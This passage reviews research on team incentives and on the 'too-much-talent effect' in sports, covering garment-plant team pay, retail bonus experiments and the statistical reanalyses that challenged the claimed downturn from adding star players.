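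Wageman found that the task mainly affected cooperation, while the reward mainly affected effort. She and Baker later found much the same in the laboratory. A firm that wants technicians to help one another may have to change their work, because a group bonus alone might only change how hard they try.

At Xerox, technicians' preference for autonomy did not change how they responded to interdependent tasks or rewards. The preference depended on how interdependent their work already was. A manager who asks staff whether they would like to work in teams may therefore learn more about their present jobs than about how they would respond to new ones.

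### A garment plant that moved to team pay

Technicians' work is hard to count, but a garment plant can record each worker's output. In *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) studied a plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose 14% on average.

The spillover model would not predict this gain from group pay alone, because one worker's sewing is unlikely to add more to each colleague's output than to the worker's own. But the plant reorganized the work when it changed the pay, so some of the gain may have come from working in teams rather than the group piece rate. Team members could also see who was slowing them down.

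The workers' choices about joining teams also affected the result. The most productive workers tended to join first. Many of them earned less afterwards, which suggests they valued something about teamwork besides money. The earliest teams gained the most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined. A plant that moved everyone into teams at once might therefore gain less than the early results suggest.

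Hamilton and colleagues also compared teams with the same average ability and found that those with a wider spread of ability produced more. In a modular task, the spread would make no difference, because two workers who each sew 100 pieces produce the same total as a pair who sew 80 and 120. The result therefore suggests that team members affected one another. Slower workers may have learned from faster ones, or a fast worker may have pressed the rest to accept a higher pace. Kremer's basic model, in which nobody learns from a better colleague, predicts that a wider spread lowers output.

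The study covered one plant and had no randomly chosen comparison group. It shows that group pay can accompany a substantial rise in output even where a firm can measure each worker's output, but it doesn't show how much the same teams would have produced on individual pay.

Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw (2001) compared production lines in manufacturing and found that teams raised productivity more on complex lines, and more where the firm also had group incentive pay. This fits the Xerox result that the organization of work and the reward should match. However, firms choose which lines get teams and presumably start where they expect the largest benefit.

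### Pay differences and field experiments

*Pay Dispersion and Workforce Performance* (Shaw, Gupta and Delery, 2002) compares trucking companies and concrete pipe plants where employees' pay differed a lot with others in the same industry that paid everyone about the same. Firms with larger pay differences performed better when people worked independently and the firm had formal individual incentives, while firms with smaller differences performed better when the work was interdependent.

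This agrees with the theory, but the direction of cause is uncertain because a successful firm can afford larger bonuses for its best people. Pay differences also depend on how much workers' output varies, not only on the pay scheme. For example, two plants might both pay $1 per piece. If workers at one make 90, 100 and 110 pieces and workers at the other make 50, 100 and 150, pay differs much more at the second plant.

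Professional baseball does not fit the pattern well. *The Performance Effects of Pay Dispersion on Individuals and Organizations* (Bloom, 1999) found that teams with more equal pay did better, even though researchers usually treat baseball as a sport of individual contributions. Players may resent large pay gaps whatever their task.

Field experiments can test whether bonuses cause better performance by choosing at random which workplaces get them. In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) introduced a team bonus in randomly selected shops of a 193-shop retail chain. Sales and the number of customers each rose by 3%. Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2022) studied a Dutch retail chain in *Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance* and estimated a smaller gain of 1.5 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The bonus worked better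 in stores where staff were already more closely knit, as one would expect if such colleagues are less willing to free ride.

These effects are much smaller than the 14% at the garment plant, where the work changed too. The retail experiments compared a team bonus with no bonus. Neither tested individual bonuses, which might have raised sales more or made shop assistants compete for the same customers.

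### Can a team have too much talent?

Sports leagues record individual and team results in more detail than most firms do, and their players move between teams. In *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) used these records to test whether adding top players can eventually make a team worse. They expected this in football and basketball, where players have to coordinate, but not in baseball.

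People seem to assume that adding more top performers always helps a group. When Swaab and colleagues asked 37 people to predict the performance of firms with different shares of top employees, the predictions kept rising until the share reached 100%. Another 37 people chose a national football team from equal numbers of top and ordinary players for each position. They filled an average of 9.7 of the 11 places with top players.

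For the sports records, the researchers calculated the share of top players in each squad and fitted a curve relating this share to the team's results:

| Sport | Who counted as a top player | Team records | Average share of top players | Peak of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | National players with contracts at the world's highest-earning clubs | 415 | 7% | 60% |
| Basketball | Top third of the league by estimated wins added | 297 | 34% | 51% |
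| Baseball | Top third of the league by wins above replacement | 300 | 34% | None in the observed range |

The football data covered national teams' world ranking points during qualification for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups, and the basketball and baseball data covered ten seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA) and Major League Baseball. The peaks follow from the published coefficients for the models without control variables. The fitted curves for football and basketball fall after their peaks, which Swaab and colleagues took as evidence that adding another top player would harm the team.

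"The Too-Much-Talent Effect" suggests that when a team has too many stars, they compete for status instead of coordinating, and compares them to high-laying hens that fight in a crowded cage. The analogy to Muir's hens is loose because Muir did not vary the number of high layers in a cage.

To test the explanation in basketball, Swaab and colleagues measured coordination by combining assists (passes that lead to a score), the percentage of shots that went in, and defensive rebounds. When they took coordination into account, the curve for wins bent less. But their estimates don't fit the explanation well. With control variables included, the fitted curve for wins peaks when 44% of the squad are top players, and the curve for coordination peaks at 59%. Between 44% and 59%, wins decline while coordination is still improving, so worse coordination can't explain that decline.

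### How a fitted curve can fall when results do not

The curve that Swaab and colleagues fitted is a quadratic:

performance = c + b₁ × share + b₂ × share²

If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve rises, peaks at a share of −b₁/(2b₂), and then falls. It is symmetrical about the peak. A quadratic can fit results that rise steeply and then level off only by bending, so it must eventually turn down.

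Suppose teams with more stars always win more games, but each extra star adds less than the one before. Fitting a quadratic to the five results below gives wins = 20.8 + 20.9 × stars − 3.29 × stars²:

| Stars in the team | Actual wins | Wins on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 52 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 53 | 52.0 |

On the curve, the fourth star lowers the number of wins by two, although in the data it adds one. With enough teams, b₂ would be statistically significant because results level off. A significant b₂ shows only that the relationship isn't a straight line.

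*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (Nelson and Simonsohn, 2014) used the talent paper to illustrate this problem and proposed a simple alternative. A researcher splits the data at a point, fits one straight line to the lower values and another to the higher ones, and concludes that too much of something is harmful only if the first line clearly rises and the second clearly falls. In the example above, a line through the teams with two, three and four stars rises by 1.5 wins per star.

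The result can depend on where the researcher splits the data. Nelson and Simonsohn first split it at the peak of the quadratic. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) found in simulations that this was the least powerful choice tested, and introduced a procedure that moves the split to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence. It also showed that a quadratic regression can wrongly indicate a downturn every time when the true relationship is logarithmic, which keeps rising but ever more slowly.

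### The reanalysis of the basketball records

Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021), in *Never too much*, applied Simonsohn's procedure to the ten NBA seasons. They first reproduced the quadratic curve, which peaked when 52% of a squad were top players. Only 27 of the 297 team seasons (9%) lay beyond that point, so most of the evidence for the curve's shape came from teams on the rising side.

They then fitted two separate lines, and repeated the analysis with 64 seasons:

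| | 10 seasons | 64 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Team seasons | 297 | 1,417 |
| Peak of the quadratic | 52% | 62% |
| Team seasons beyond the peak | 27 | 13 |
| Split between the two lines | 43% | 45% |
| Slope of the first line | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Slope of the second line | 0.09 (p = .743) | 0.31 (p = .013) |

A slope of 0.71 means that a team whose share of top players is 10 percentage points higher wins about 7 percentage points more of its games, or nearly six more in an 82-game season. Above the split, wins still rise with the share of top players, but the slope of 0.31 from 64 seasons corresponds to only about two and a half more wins.

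The ten-season slope is statistically indistinguishable from flat, but its p-value implies a margin of error from about four fewer wins to five more for the same 10-point difference, so these data alone don't rule out a moderate decline. The longer record is stronger evidence because it makes an average decline in wins at shares above 45% unlikely. It can't rule out harm at the highest shares, since only 13 team seasons had a share above 62% and none exceeded 67%.

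Basketball changed considerably over the 64 seasons, so a pooled result could hide a decline in some periods. Gula and colleagues analysed periods separately to allow for rule changes and again found no support for a too-much-talent effect. They also found no such effect using other cut-offs for top talent or other measures of players' skill. A logarithmic curve usually fitted the data better than a quadratic one.

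They also repeated the analysis of coordination, and the bend was no longer statistically significant in the ten-season data. In the longer record, the estimated peak was at a higher share of top players than any team had.

### The original authors' response and the football evidence

Swaab and colleagues agreed to run the first version of the two-line test, and Nelson and Simonsohn published the results. The second line fell significantly in basketball (p = .026) but not in football (p = .53). Baseball showed no downturn, as Swaab and colleagues had predicted.

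The basketball result seems to contradict the later reanalysis. Gelman (2016), in *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?*, explains that Swaab and colleagues found no significant decline with the measure of talent in their main text, and found one only after switching to a measure from their article's supplement. Because the result depends on the choice of measure, it only weakly supports a general claim about teams.

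In their written response, Swaab and colleagues conceded that their strongest argument, that more talent can lower performance, "may not be as robust as we initially thought". They added, fairly, that even a levelling off matters for hiring, because a club that pays heavily for another star may get nothing for the money. Gelman replied that the people in their first survey had already expected each increase in talent to help less than the one before, so a levelling off does not overturn common sense in the way Swaab and colleagues had originally claimed.

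The football claim was based on even fewer teams. Gelman credits Jeremy Koster, a reader, with noticing that top players made up only 7% of the average national squad, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The fitted peak of 60% is more than three standard deviations above that average. When Gelman drew the published curve only for shares up to 50%, it showed no decline.

National squads are a poor place to look for teams full of stars because countries, unlike clubs, can't buy players. In a study also titled *Never too much*, Graf and Bilalić (2024) analysed 780 records from 42 seasons of seven top European leagues and found that more talent always went with more success. Bilalić also worked on the basketball reanalysis, so the research teams overlap, but the two studies use different sports and data.

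### What diminishing returns can and can't show

The finding that has held up is that each additional top player tends to help less than the one before. Basketball players' contributions probably interact, since five people share one ball and a second great scorer takes some shots that the first would have made. The shrinking benefit might seem to confirm this, because in a modular task an extra player of a given quality would add the same amount to any team.

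But results can level off for other reasons. A team that already wins 80% of its games has little room to improve its record, even if another star adds as many points as before. The share of top players is also a crude measure that gives the best player in the league the same weight as one who barely reaches the top third.

The contrast with baseball is less clear than it first appears, because finding a significant bend in one sport and not in another is not enough to show that the sports differ. Without control variables, the baseball curve also bent downwards, with borderline statistical significance. The bend was smaller than in basketball, but baseball teams' winning percentages also vary only about half as much. Relative to that variation, the published coefficients with control variables imply a bend in baseball about half as large as in basketball, and a difference of this size could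 well be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to interdependence, because these sports differ in many other ways. Baseball is also not fully modular. A home run scores one run if the bases are empty and four if teammates are on all three, so its value depends on what the previous batters did. Swaab and colleagues suggested that future research vary interdependence directly.

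### Who joins which team, and who gets to play

Players and clubs choose each other, which can make talent look more or less important to winning than it is. A rich club can afford better coaches, doctors and training grounds as well as better players, so some of the success attributed to its players may come from its other spending. Stars may also prefer to join clubs that are already winning. But in a league that limits total wages, a team with several stars may have to fill its remaining places with cheap players. If that team does worse than expected, the cause may be the weaker players rather than rivalry among the stars.

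In Europe's five biggest football leagues, wages took between 65% and 98% of revenue in 2021, according to figures cited by Henriques Pereira and Lang (2025). Their paper, *Transforming talent into performance*, points out that the same level of talent can produce very different results at different clubs, and that some highly regarded players fail after a transfer while others thrive at a club that suits them better. Counting top players misses these differences because it gives a player the same value at every club.

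Gerhards and Mutz (2017), in *Who wins the Championship*, tried to allow for several of these influences at once. They examined twelve European leagues over five seasons, including each squad's market value, internal inequality, cultural diversity and player turnover. But market values rise when a team wins, so even this measure of talent partly reflects the success it is meant to explain.

The same difficulty affects the individual ratings used in basketball and baseball. Estimated wins added and wins above replacement are meant to measure a player's marginal contribution, but they are calculated from what he did alongside particular teammates. A forward who receives excellent passes will get a higher rating than he would on another team, and the rating may miss the contribution of a player who makes others better without scoring. In baseball, top-player share and winning percentage had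 a correlation of 0.72. Some of that correlation is probably arithmetic, because a team whose players have many estimated wins will usually have many actual wins.

Changes within one team can be just as hard to interpret. Swaab and colleagues describe how Louis van Gaal cut the number of players from elite clubs when he took over the Dutch national team, which then qualified for the 2014 World Cup without losing a game. But the team also had a new coach. Swaab and colleagues also mention the Miami Heat, who disappointed in the 2010–2011 NBA season and won the title a year later, when two of their stars had injuries. By then, however, the players had also had another season to learn to play together.

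Playing time affects both how much talent a team appears to have and how much it gains from adding more. Only five basketball players per team are on the court at once, and estimated wins added is a season total, so it depends on how long a player plays. A good player on a strong team may spend much of the season on the bench and fall outside the top third, though he would have reached it at a weaker club. His team then seems to have less talent than it does. If it added another star, he would take some of his minutes from someone nearly as good, so the gain would be small even if all the players got on and coordinated well.
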